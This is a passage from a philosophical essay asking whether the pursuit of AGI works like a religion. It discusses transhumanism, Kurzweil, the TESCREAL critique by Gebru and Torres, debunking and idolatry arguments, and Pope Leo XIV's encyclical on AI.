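Epstein anticipates the reply that all this is partly a joke, and he answers by citing Lincoln Cannon, a leading Mormon transhumanist who is plainly sincere. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Cannon says that the Christian resurrection of the dead and the singularity, the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence, are "the same thing" in his mind. But he already had a religion and fitted AI into it, so his case doesn't show that AGI works as a religion for engineers who have none.

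The AI world's quarrels also look religious. In 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman, commentators described the split between people who wanted to speed AI up and people who wanted to slow it down as a "religious schism". According to Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the usual accusation was that both sides behaved like the devout while professing no supernatural beliefs. Émile Torres sees the two camps as a family that shares a faith but is divided by a "clash of eschatologies", meaning rival accounts of how the world ends. Ozy Brennan, a writer from the rationalist community around LessWrong, partly agrees. Brennan told RNS that Lutherans most hate "a different kind of Lutheran", and described parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct.

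Brennan still objects to grouping everyone together. Brennan reads the investor Marc Andreessen as expecting AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many people who work on AI safety expect it either to kill everyone or to make them immortal. Andreessen himself uses the religious comparison to attack his opponents. After someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home in April 2026, Andreessen blamed the "apocalypse cult" of people who fear AI, although they overwhelmingly condemned the attack.

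A religion that included both Andreessen and Yudkowsky couldn't explain the pursuit of AGI, because Yudkowsky wants the law to stop it. Most of the people in these disputes believe that superintelligence is possible and would matter enormously, but people who agree that something matters enormously often disagree about what to do.

### Purpose and the fear of death

Some people get from AGI what others get from religion, and a few say so. When AP News asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil whether he considers AI his religion, he eventually answered "yes", and said that his expectations about technology affect how he thinks about being here and what he does. He predicts that by 2045 people will have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence a millionfold. Epstein describes him as taking hundreds of pills and supplements a day to avoid dying shortly before the technology arrives.

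Torres grew up in an evangelical church, lost their faith, and found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", but later became one of the movement's fiercest critics. In Torres's account, the beliefs that drive the AI race include the promise of immortality, a paradise without suffering and a civilisation in the literal heavens. People who die too early to see these can have their bodies frozen in the hope of resurrection.

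Epstein's explanation is fear of death. In *Tech Agnostic*, as quoted in RealClearReligion's *AI Is Not God* (2025), he describes death as a scourge of Biblical proportions from which technology is supposed to save humanity. He thinks nonreligious people want to escape their mortality as much as anyone, and that some want an even bigger story than the old religions told.

People inside the AI companies have noticed the resemblance. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2023 that he sometimes thinks much of the enthusiasm for AGI is "misplaced religious impulses" in people who grew up in a secular culture. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* about AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he called it dangerous to think of technological goals in religious terms. In *The Adolescence of Technology*,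 published in January 2026, he also urged readers not to think about AI's risks in a "quasi-religious way", and said that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them.

Both men were describing other people, and a company benefits from seeming more sober than its rivals. The men's remarks are still useful testimony, because they know the industry well and gain nothing from suggesting that many of its enthusiasts are confused.

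Other readers think Amodei has the impulse himself. Continuations' *Machina Deus* finds a "deep longing" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, under what it calls a veneer of rational argument. Amodei can't refute this reading, because any numbers and footnotes he adds become part of the veneer. A fairer test is whether he says what would prove him wrong. In the 2026 essay he writes that powerful AI could be one or two years away or considerably further, and that his concerns may be moot if progress is slower than he imagines. But he also calls humanity's passage through this period "inevitable", which is closer to prophecy.

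Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College, told AP News that human beings are "inherently religious", and that AI may appeal to people in Silicon Valley who have given up the ordinary ways of finding meaning. This may well be true of Kurzweil. But if everyone is inherently religious, anything a secular person cares about deeply can count as a substitute for God, and the theory doesn't distinguish AGI from those other things.

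The theory also has to explain why some tech workers are taking up traditional religion. Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* reports that a Catholic discussion group in San Francisco grew from 40 people at its first event to more than 600, and that clergy say tech workers are joining their churches. Geraci suggests that people feel anxious about what they are building and look for other answers. If so, AGI is giving these people a need for religion that it doesn't meet.

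Religious activity at AI companies is weak evidence that AI is itself a religion, though critics sometimes cite it. The taz essay mentions Christian prayer groups at Google DeepMind as a sign of the industry's spiritual mood, but Christians at prayer are worshipping God rather than AI. Berkman Klein Center's *Faith in Anthropic* (2026) describes a gathering on AI and religion that Anthropic hosted in San Francisco. Anthropic was treating religion as a source of advice when it invited religious thinkers to talk about human wisdom.

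### Where the ideas came from

The historian David Noble made the broadest case that AI research has religious origins in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He argued that from about the ninth century, some Christian thinkers began to see the practical arts as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam lost in the Fall. Noble traced this hope through monks and Renaissance thinkers to Francis Bacon, and then to modern projects including atomic weapons, spaceflight and genetic engineering. He thought AI researchers had inherited it as a wish to free the immortal mind from the body.

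Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) finds the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses in the writings of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Those apocalypses were meant to encourage people in hard times, and promised believers a new world and glorious new bodies fit to live in it. In Kurzweil and Moravec's version, people need to escape the frail biological body, ever faster computers bring the new world, and human minds move into machines. Geraci told AP News that these writers "slide out God" and substitute supposed laws of science.

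Ideas can resemble religious ones without coming from them. Everyone dies, so people in unrelated cultures could hope for new bodies independently. To show that one idea came from another, a historian has to connect particular people, which is sometimes possible here. The Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin predicted that minds would converge on a final unity with God. Noema describes this forecast about the future of intelligence as entirely religious at root. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was Teilhard's friend and wrote the introduction to the English edition of his best-known book.

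So part of the lineage is real, but it runs through transhumanism, which is only one of AI's sources. The philosopher Seth Lazar told RNS that Torres and Timnit Gebru's account, which traces the AGI race to seven overlapping movements with transhumanism at the core, ignores many other strands in AI's history. One of these is the Dartmouth proposal, which did not promise eternal life. Noble's thesis is similarly weak because it covers so much of Western technology, including rockets, that it gives no special reason to call AGI religious.

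Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, traces the story that AI will either save us or kill us all back to the Greek myth of the bronze giant Talos and to twentieth-century science fiction, but she is more interested in what such stories do now. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski found that the Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea used their origin myths as charters. A story about ancestors who emerged from the ground at a particular spot justified their descendants' claim to the land. Schmer-Galunder argues that founders who cast themselves as visionaries are claiming authority in the same way. On this account, it makes little difference whether the story came from religion or fiction.

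### The comparison with conspiracy theories

Some critics think that religion is the wrong comparison. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an article for MIT Technology Review, argues that belief in AGI has several features of a conspiracy theory:

- It has no precise definition, so believers can adapt it and nobody can debunk it.
- Its predicted date keeps moving, and the belief survives.
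- Believers think they have seen a hidden truth that other people miss.
- It offers transcendence, a better world for those who understand what is coming.

Heaven admits that the analogy isn't perfect. A conspiracy theorist normally claims that a small group is secretly causing events, but there is no conspiracy here, since OpenAI says openly that it is trying to build AGI. Conspiracy theorists also don't usually build the thing they believe in, whereas within a year of Heaven's article OpenAI had released a system that meets some published definitions of AGI.

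The repeatedly postponed date for AGI is also weak evidence that its pursuit works like a religion. Engineers have missed their target dates for fusion power for decades, which shows only that they are overoptimistic. Heaven's complaint would be stronger if believers in AGI never set a date that anyone could check, but OpenAI has promised an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI misses that date, the strength of the complaint will depend on whether the company admits a mistake or redefines its terms.

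Heaven's strongest point, about definitions, repeats the objection that AGI is vague. The comparison to a conspiracy theory is insulting and adds little to that objection. Heaven also argues that the story of AGI serves the companies telling it, but that could be so even if the story were entirely correct.

### Three hard cases

A checklist for religion should fit a church but not people who are only doing a job, and it should not fit every cause that people care about. The table applies the features that critics mention to these three cases and, for comparison, to a devoted believer in AGI.

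| Feature | AI church | Devoted believer in AGI | Engineer with no view on AGI | Committed climate activist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a superhuman being | Yes | Expects one | No | No |
| One concern above all others | Yes | Yes | No | Often |
| Ritual and close community | Yes | Sometimes | Only the office party | Often |
| Coming catastrophe or rescue | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Promise of life after death | Sometimes | Often | No | No |

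The question is easiest to answer for literal churches. Besides Way of the Future, taz describes "The Church of AI", whose members want to create an AI being that will support, care for and control their community. They say they combine the aim of religion with the method of science. This group meets both definitions of religion.

The climate movement is a harder case. In a 2003 speech, the novelist Michael Crichton argued that environmentalism copies Christianity, with an unspoiled Eden, a fall into pollution, a coming judgement day and salvation through sustainability. Some climate protesters walk in silent processions wearing red robes and white face paint. In a 2009 British employment tribunal case, Tim Nicholson said that his belief in man-made climate change affected what he ate, where he lived, how he travelled, and his hopes and fears. The judge ruled that such a belief could qualify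 for the same legal protection as a religious one.

A serious climate activist passes most of the functional tests for religion, because those tests pick out people who care intensely about something, believe that time is short and spend their lives with others who agree. Some AGI researchers fit that description, but so did suffragettes, and fitting it doesn't show that someone holds their beliefs on faith.

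Devoted AGI believers differ from activists in two rows of the table. People in the climate movement don't expect to meet a superhuman intelligence or to live forever because of it. This supports a narrower comparison, between traditional religion and people who hope AGI will make them immortal. Tegmark, who takes the dangers of advanced AI very seriously, makes about the same distinction. He told AP News that the scientific case for Kurzweil's kind of future is no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife.

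People can work toward AGI without treating it as a religion. An engineer may improve a model's memory because the problem is interesting and the pay is good, and her work advances AGI as much as a believer's would. A company can therefore pursue AGI with a few believers at the top and a staff who mostly don't think about it.

### How common is the devotion?

No published survey appears to have measured how many AI workers are devoted to AGI in any of these senses. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task and whether the outcome would be good or bad. Their answers were forecasts, and someone can forecast AGI for 2047 without getting a sense of purpose from it.

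Surveys about religion have the opposite limitation, because they don't ask about AGI. Big Think reports a Pew survey in which 33% of American scientists said they believed in God and another 18% in a higher power. Among those under 35, the two groups together made up about two thirds. The survey covered scientists of all kinds, but the figures are a reason not to assume that technical people lack religious beliefs and turn to AGI to fill the gap. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) propose that the spread of robots and AI helps explain why religion is declining in many parts of the world. Even if they are right, people who lose their religion as automation spreads don't necessarily start believing in AGI instead.

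The evidence comes mostly from interviews with founders and from journalists looking for striking scenes. AP News notes that transhumanist views like Kurzweil's have become more widespread but are still not universal in Silicon Valley. A useful survey would ask AI workers whether they expect AGI to help them avoid death, whether they would stay in their jobs if they came to think that was impossible, and how many of their close friends share their views. It would also ask matching questions of people in other demanding jobs, such as cancer researchers.

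## If it resembles a religion, is that a reason to reject it?

If a survey found that most people building AGI look to it for purpose and for rescue from death, a critic would still have to explain why this counts against AGI. The critic could argue that the builders have no good reason for their beliefs, or that they trust a machine in a way nobody should, even if all their beliefs about it are true.

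### The debunking argument

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified because its cause has no connection with whether it is true. The philosopher Richard Joyce gives the example of a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo. Someone who learns that they believe this only because they swallowed the pill should stop believing it, at least until they look it up.

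A critic of AGI can put longing in the place of the pill:

1. People believe in AGI because they long for transcendence, meaning something beyond ordinary mortal life.
2. This longing would make them believe in AGI whether or not the belief was true.
3. If the cause of a belief would have produced it whether or not it was true, the belief is unjustified.
4. So belief in AGI is unjustified.

An essay on the Catholic website Aleteia supports the first premise by applying the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor's account of modern life to AI. In *A Secular Age* (2007), Taylor describes people before modern times as having "porous" selves. They felt open to a world full of meaning, in which a relic might heal them or a spirit possess them. Modern people have "buffered" selves. They see themselves as self-contained and choose their own purposes. According to the essay, the old longing survives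 this change and attaches to something new, so the singularity replaces the rapture and the uploaded mind replaces resurrection.

This may explain why some secular people find AGI so attractive. But Taylor is describing almost everyone in a modern secular country, and most of them don't expect a machine to rescue them. Something else must explain why AI researchers in particular believe in AGI, most obviously that they have watched machines learn to write, program and prove theorems. The debunking argument works only against people who believe in AGI more because of their longing than because of this evidence.

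Religious critics have a further problem with the second premise. Aleteia quotes Augustine's line to God, "our heart is restless until it rests in you", by which Augustine meant that the longing leads to something real. C. S. Lewis used the same idea to argue for Christianity in *Mere Christianity*, writing that if nothing in this world can satisfy a desire, the most likely explanation is that people belong to another world. A Christian who claims that the longing for transcendence has nothing to do with truth gives up that argument.

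Aleteia's essayist avoids the problem by objecting only that the longing "goes looking in the wrong place". That is a reason not to hope for salvation from AGI, but it doesn't show that researchers are wrong about what machines will be able to do. A Buddhist could object to the longing itself, since the Buddha taught that craving for continued existence is a cause of suffering.

### Bad origins and good evidence

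People often reply to debunking arguments by citing the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim false or bad merely because of its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Nobody rejects the structure because of the dream, since chemists have confirmed it in other ways.

A careful debunker avoids this fallacy by arguing only that a belief is unjustified, since an unjustified belief can still be true. Sigmund Freud, who thought that religious beliefs came from wishes, made this point in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927) with the example of a middle-class girl who believes that a prince will come and marry her. Her wish produced the belief, but princes have occasionally married such girls. Kekulé's belief in the benzene ring would likewise have been unjustified, though true, if the dream had been his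 only evidence.

People can start to believe something because they want it to be true and then find good evidence for it. In 1990, Ray Kurzweil, who considers AI his religion, extrapolated the trend in chess programs' performance and predicted that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years people would create most text by dictating it to computers, but they didn't. Anyone can check whether these predictions came true without knowing how Kurzweil feels about death.

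Religious people sometimes make checkable forecasts too. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, some decided that the date had been right but the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could check it. The difference between evidence and faith here is whether people let a failed forecast count against their view, as ARC Prize did after it underestimated how efficiently GPT-6 Astra would solve its games.

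"Belief in AGI" also covers several beliefs, some with much better evidence than others. Researchers can test whether a machine matches people at a given task, but not yet whether AGI would let people live indefinitely. Dario Amodei hopes that AI will speed up research on ageing so much that most people alive today can live as long as they want. In the passage that the political magazine Palladium quotes, he adds that "there's certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible". The debunking argument has some force here because the wish is strong and the evidence is thin, and Amodei's caveat is the right response to it.

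### The same argument against the critics

AGI's defenders can make the same argument against its critics. Many people want to believe that human beings are special, and that wish isn't a reliable guide to the truth either. Alan Turing noticed this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he described a "heads in the sand" objection that the consequences of thinking machines would be so dreadful that we had better hope and believe they can't exist. He thought that people rarely said this openly but that it affected most of those who considered the question. He didn't think the objection needed refuting, and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate.

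The belief that humans are special also has religious roots. Palladium repeats the common observation that modern humanism is often a secular version of *imago Dei*, the doctrine that God made human beings in his own image. If religious roots were enough to discredit a belief, a secular critic could not object to AGI on the grounds of human dignity.

Most people would rather keep human dignity than accept that principle, and they are right. But dignity is in one way more vulnerable to debunking than a forecast about AGI, because no experiment could confirm it. Its defenders have to give reasons that make sense outside the religion it came from, such as that people can suffer and have plans for their own lives. So does anyone who claims that a world run by superintelligent machines would be wonderful.

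The debunking argument is still useful as advice about whom to trust. When a person badly wants something to be true, their confidence is poor evidence for it. If a surgeon owns shares in the company that makes the implant he recommends, a sensible patient asks to see the trial results, though she doesn't conclude that the implant is useless. Similarly, when someone who longs for immortality says that AGI will deliver it, listeners should ask what that person has measured and what would change their mind. They should ask the same of someone who is sure that no machine will ever think.

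### The charge of idolatry

The charge of idolatry doesn't depend on the quality of anyone's evidence. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI and human intelligence from the last months of Pope Francis's papacy, names AGI in paragraph 104 and says that some people who have lost touch with the transcendent are tempted to look for meaning in AI. Paragraph 105 condemns putting a human artifact in God's place as idolatry, and paragraph 106 says nobody should ever ascribe "undue worth" to AI.

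The argument can be set out like this:

1. People should not place ultimate trust in anything they have made.
2. AGI would be something that people have made.
3. Some people look to AGI for ultimate things, such as meaning or salvation.
4. So those people are doing wrong.

Progress in AI can't refute the charge of idolatry, because a machine that cured every disease would still be an artifact, and worshipping it would still be idolatry. The Vatican even thinks that AI's abilities make the danger worse, because AI can speak, or at least appears to, unlike the idols mocked in the Psalms, which have mouths but do not speak.

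But the conclusion concerns how people regard AGI, not whether they may build it. One passage the Vatican cites is the story of the golden calf, which the Israelites made and worshipped. A few chapters later in Exodus, the craftsman Bezalel makes golden furnishings for the tabernacle on God's instructions, so the Israelites' offence was worshipping the calf rather than making things from gold. On this reasoning, an engineer who thinks of AGI as a useful tool isn't an idolater.

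Jewish tradition also has a story about an artificial man. The sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to dust. The story appears in the Talmud as an example of what righteous people have the power to do, with no criticism of Rava for making the man.

The first premise of the idolatry argument makes sense even without God. Erich Fromm, a psychoanalyst raised in an Orthodox Jewish family who later stopped believing in God, argued in *The Sane Society* (1955) that the Hebrew prophets objected to idolatry mainly because people put their own powers into a thing they make, then bow down to it as though the powers belonged to it. The Vatican makes nearly the same point, writing that people who deify AI are really worshipping humanity, which becomes "enslaved to its own work".

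For a non-believer, the objection becomes a practical rule against giving a machine authority that nobody can question or overrule, because the people who choose its training data and aims can make mistakes. OpenAI accepts something like this rule in its November 2026 statement that people must remain in control. A company can therefore pursue AGI and obey the rule if it can build an AGI that people can overrule.

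### What Leo XIV wrote

Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in 2025, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May, 135 years after Leo XIII signed *Rerum novarum*, on the conditions of industrial workers. A cardinal usually presents an encyclical, but Leo presented this one himself on 25 May, with Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, sitting beside him.

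Leo organizes *Magnifica humanitas* around two construction projects from the Bible. At Babel, people try to build a tower that reaches heaven, and God scatters them. Leo uses Babel to represent technology that a few powerful people direct for power and efficiency. In the Book of Nehemiah, the people of Jerusalem rebuild their city walls together, with different families repairing different stretches. Leo wants AI development to be more like that.

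Several of his criticisms apply to ideas that are common among AGI's supporters. In paragraph 113 he warns against treating intelligence as an absolute. In paragraphs 115 to 117 he criticises transhumanism and the hope of technical "salvation". He recognises that transhumanists disagree with one another, but he finds their ideas in some centres of technological power. In paragraphs 118 to 120 he defends the worth of the human limits that transhumanists want to escape, because he thinks people grow through them. For instance, someone who falls ill and has to accept help may learn patience and trust.

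Other paragraphs are about power. In paragraph 110 Leo calls for "disarming" AI, by which he means freeing it from a mentality of armed competition that he sees in the economy as well as in war. In paragraph 107 he argues that aligning AI with human values isn't enough, because somebody has to choose the values. A more moral AI won't do, he writes, "if that morality is determined by a few". In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom welcomes this passage. Leo wants political involvement strong enough to slow AI down, so that communities can still take part and ask questions.

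The encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) treats this as a serious failure, especially since *Antiqua et nova* had discussed both AGI and catastrophic risk sixteen months earlier. The article also criticizes Leo for recommending retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, which would do little good if machines could do most jobs. The encyclical is therefore at most an indirect objection to AGI. Leo criticizes a view of what human beings are and what would improve their lives, and people who work on ordinary software could hold that view too.

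Pope Leo XIV isn't hostile to AI as such. In September, he expressed hope that AI and related technologies would improve the diagnosis and treatment of disease and strengthen food and energy systems (Leo XIV, 2026, *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences*). Later that month, on a flight back from France, he told reporters that he was not "in panic mode" about an AI catastrophe but that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, 2026, *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*).

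Leo came closest to rejecting AGI as a goal on 30 October, when he addressed AI researchers and other experts at the Vatican. According to Valledaostaglocal's *Mai delegare all’intelligenza artificiale la decisione di togliere una vita umana* (2026), he said that a reliable system that stays at people's service is preferable to an extremely powerful one whose effects are hard to predict and control. He also said that society can redirect AI and, when necessary, refuse it. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* lists this point first, in the words "the future of artificial intelligence is not pre-determined", which contradicts builders who describe powerful AI as inevitable.

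Some of Leo's opponents have attacked him instead of his arguments. *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, an article in the pro-Leo newsletter Letters from Leo, reports that the investor Peter Thiel accused him of "working for the Chinese Communists". Haggstrom, who is friendlier to Leo, thinks an AI system very likely wrote large parts of the encyclical. Even if both men were right, rejecting what Leo says about transhumanism for either reason would be a genetic fallacy.

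### What a non-believer can accept

Haggstrom shares many of Leo's worries but not his faith. He agrees with Leo's warning in paragraph 107 about letting a few people set AI's morality, and with his statement in paragraph 98 that even AI's designers have only a limited understanding of how it works. Neither point depends on belief in God, and neither does Leo's call in October for institutions with shared standards and independent oversight, which he described as the "most urgent" need, according to AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*.

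Haggstrom rejects paragraph 99, where Leo writes that AI systems only imitate some functions of human intelligence and "do not understand what they produce". He points out that this is hard to reconcile with the paragraph before it, because if nobody knows how these systems represent the world internally, it is hard to be sure that they understand nothing. He also argues that describing an AI as only adapting statistically to data doesn't show that it lacks understanding, since a brain can likewise be described as only atoms bumping into one another. Leo can answer that people also have immortal souls. Haggstrom thinks this answer is mistaken but coherent, and he respects it more than the same denial from secular critics, because they can't appeal to souls.

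Palladium explains that evidence from AI models is unlikely to change Leo's mind because he follows personalism, a Catholic philosophy that locates human dignity in a spiritual capacity to know and love God. On this view, a machine that knew all of moral philosophy and always behaved well still wouldn't be a moral being. But a machine without a soul might be able to do most people's jobs or escape human control. Paragraph 99 therefore gives a non-believer no reason to expect AI to stay weak or harmless. Haggstrom suspects that the paragraph explains why Leo left the risk of human extinction out of the encyclical.

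Leo's argument against legal rights for AI is also partly secular. In October he said that machines "are tools, not persons", and that giving them legal personhood could leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". Letters from Leo connects this with Megan Garcia, whom Leo met in November 2025. Her 14-year-old son had died the year before, after months of conversations with a chatbot. The newsletter warns that a company could avoid blame for such a death by claiming that its model was responsible.

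A non-believer can share this fear without agreeing that no machine could ever be a person. Legislators could keep developers fully liable even if they gave AI systems some rights. If a future system could suffer, people who took its suffering into account would not be giving it "undue worth" or worshipping it.

### Limits and disease

AGI's supporters can answer Leo's defence of human limits on moral grounds, since disease is one of those limits. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination ended it, and nobody thinks catching it made them better off. People who can relieve suffering on that scale have a duty to do so. Palladium traces this attitude to Francis Bacon, who wanted knowledge to serve "the relief of man's estate", and finds a new version of it in Amodei's hopes for longer lives.

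The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the reply to ageing in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005). In his story, a dragon eats thousands of people every day, and because nobody can stop it, respected advisers teach that a limited life is a blessing. When engineers finally kill the dragon with a missile, the king grieves for everyone who died while his people delayed. The fable contains its own debunking argument, which is that people praise mortality because they can't escape it, and would do so whether or not it was good for them. As with belief in AGI, this is a reason to ask for better arguments, but it doesn't show that the praise is mistaken.

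Leo does not object to medicine, and neither do other Christians who warn against technological salvation. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Its signatories welcome AI-based medical advances as a form of God's grace, but deny that anyone can ultimately eradicate death and disease without Christ. On this view, doctors should treat every illness they can, and people go wrong only when they expect technology to abolish human frailty.

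That distinction works for vaccinating a child and for uploading a mind, but it is hard to apply to cases in between. A drug that slowed ageing would prevent many heart attacks and cancers, so a doctor could prescribe it for the same reason as a drug that lowers cholesterol. If it worked well enough, people might live for centuries. A non-believer who objects to this needs a reason to think such lives would go badly. Bernard Williams argued in the 1970s that a person with a fixed character would eventually find an endless life unbearably boring. Even if he was right, that doesn't justify letting anyone die at 70.

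Even if Leo is wrong about limits, the duty to relieve disease supports AGI only indirectly, because it is a duty to find treatments by whatever acceptable means work best. Anyone who uses it to argue for AGI has to show that medicine needs a machine that can do nearly everything, and that the cures would be worth the risks of building one. Leo's hopes for better diagnosis don't depend on AGI, and a hospital can act on them with a program that only reads scans.

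## Do the values of AGI's builders count against the goal?

In "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres object to the values of AGI's builders, an objection that could hold even if the builders have good evidence for their forecasts and worship nothing. Gebru and Torres wanted to know how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, they concluded that the values behind much of the goal are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. They think these values reached AI through seven movements, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL.

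Their work supports three different arguments:

- Descent: AGI is a suspect goal because the ideas behind it come from eugenics.
- Motive: people should oppose AGI because those in charge want a future that most others would refuse.
- Effect: pursuing AGI does harm because the builders' values lead them to neglect the people their systems hurt.

Only the argument from descent needs the history of eugenics to be right. All three need the builders to hold the values in question.

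### The seven movements

The dates and most of the definitions below follow Globaia, which publishes a digest of the paper.

| Movement | Central idea | Began |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind | 1957 (the word), late 1980s (the movement) |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan should grow without limit, with the help of free markets | 1988 |
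| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will surpass people and transform the world | 1991 (the word) |
| Cosmism (modern) | Our descendants, including minds uploaded to computers, should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason and decide better | 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can | 2011 |
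| Longtermism | The effects of our acts on the far future matter greatly, or most | Late 2010s |

Singularitarianism is mostly a prediction, so someone can believe it and still dread what it predicts. Rationalism here refers to the community that formed around the web forum LessWrong, not to the philosophy of Descartes. Members of that community disagree about a great deal.

### Shared people and money

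Gebru and Torres have good evidence that the movements overlap. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, was an active Extropian in the 1990s and later helped found longtermism. In a public discussion with Gebru, which Truthdig published as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres adds that Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Eliezer Yudkowsky was also an Extropian before he founded LessWrong. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*.

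Some of the same people helped to start the AGI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in DeepMind and co-founded two institutes that study existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. In 2010 Demis Hassabis spoke about building AGI at the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute ran. Peter Thiel, one of the summit's founders, became an early investor in DeepMind. In 2023 Sam Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by interesting people in it and helping DeepMind get funding.

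These movements influenced the AGI companies, but it is less clear that the companies' leaders share a worldview. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies" and gives Altman and Elon Musk as examples. That definition is broad enough to include a nurse who donates a tenth of her salary to malaria charities and reads LessWrong, whatever she thinks about AGI.

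### One movement or several?

The fullest reply is Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders find strange, including that human minds aren't unique and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in voting and free speech. But Brennan thinks Torres treats everyone who holds one of these ideas as though they held them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

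Brennan's comparison also suggests that the label explains little. Someone who expects AI to transform the universe may or may not want to build it, just as an American who believes in liberal democracy may vote either way on taxes. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, for example, want governments to stop AGI development because they expect AGI to kill everyone.

Torres argues that "doomers" like Yudkowsky and "accelerationists" like Andreessen hope for the same future of space colonies and digital minds, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill us first. If that is right, whether they support AGI depends on their forecasts rather than their shared values. Those values may explain why both groups care so much. Someone who believes the fate of galaxies depends on AI is more likely to spend a career on it, whether to build it or to stop it.

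AI ethics researchers often direct the TESCREAL charge at people who worry about AGI. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes these researchers using the charge to challenge the legitimacy of alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. An objection to alignment researchers' motives is not by itself an objection to AGI.

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, reply from the political left. In a 2023 essay, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they argue that the acronym combines philosophies with incompatible principles and presents them as the project of a Silicon Valley cabal. They admit that these philosophies have flaws, but want a left-wing futurism that corrects them. They contested the acronym again on the podcast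 Bungacast, in *Are we living in fast times* (2025), where they also discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism".

Hughes and Sennesh have some historical support. J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, British scientists who wrote two of the most influential early visions of a re-engineered humanity in the 1920s, both became Marxists, and neither would have liked the Extropians' free markets. But "conspiracy" is unfair to Gebru and Torres, because they rely largely on published writings and publicly known donations. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* makes the complaint more carefully, arguing that critics can use the label to attribute the worst views of any member to all the others. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has remarked that he is apparently great friends with cosmists, though he has never met one.

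### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was too new to be included in the acronym, though Gebru suggested in the public discussion that it might have to be added. It began online in 2022, and its name parodies effective altruism. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argues that the laws of thermodynamics favour forms of life that capture and use more energy. He sees intelligence and free markets as part of this process, which he thinks people should speed up. The movement's founding documents say that it has no particular loyalty to biological life.

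Even if Verdon is right about the physics, it doesn't follow that people should help the process along. Thermodynamics also favours the decay of the human body, but nobody concludes that doctors should hasten it. The biologist T. H. Huxley made the same point about evolution in 1893, when he argued that because it produced both kindness and cruelty, it gives us no reason to prefer one to the other.

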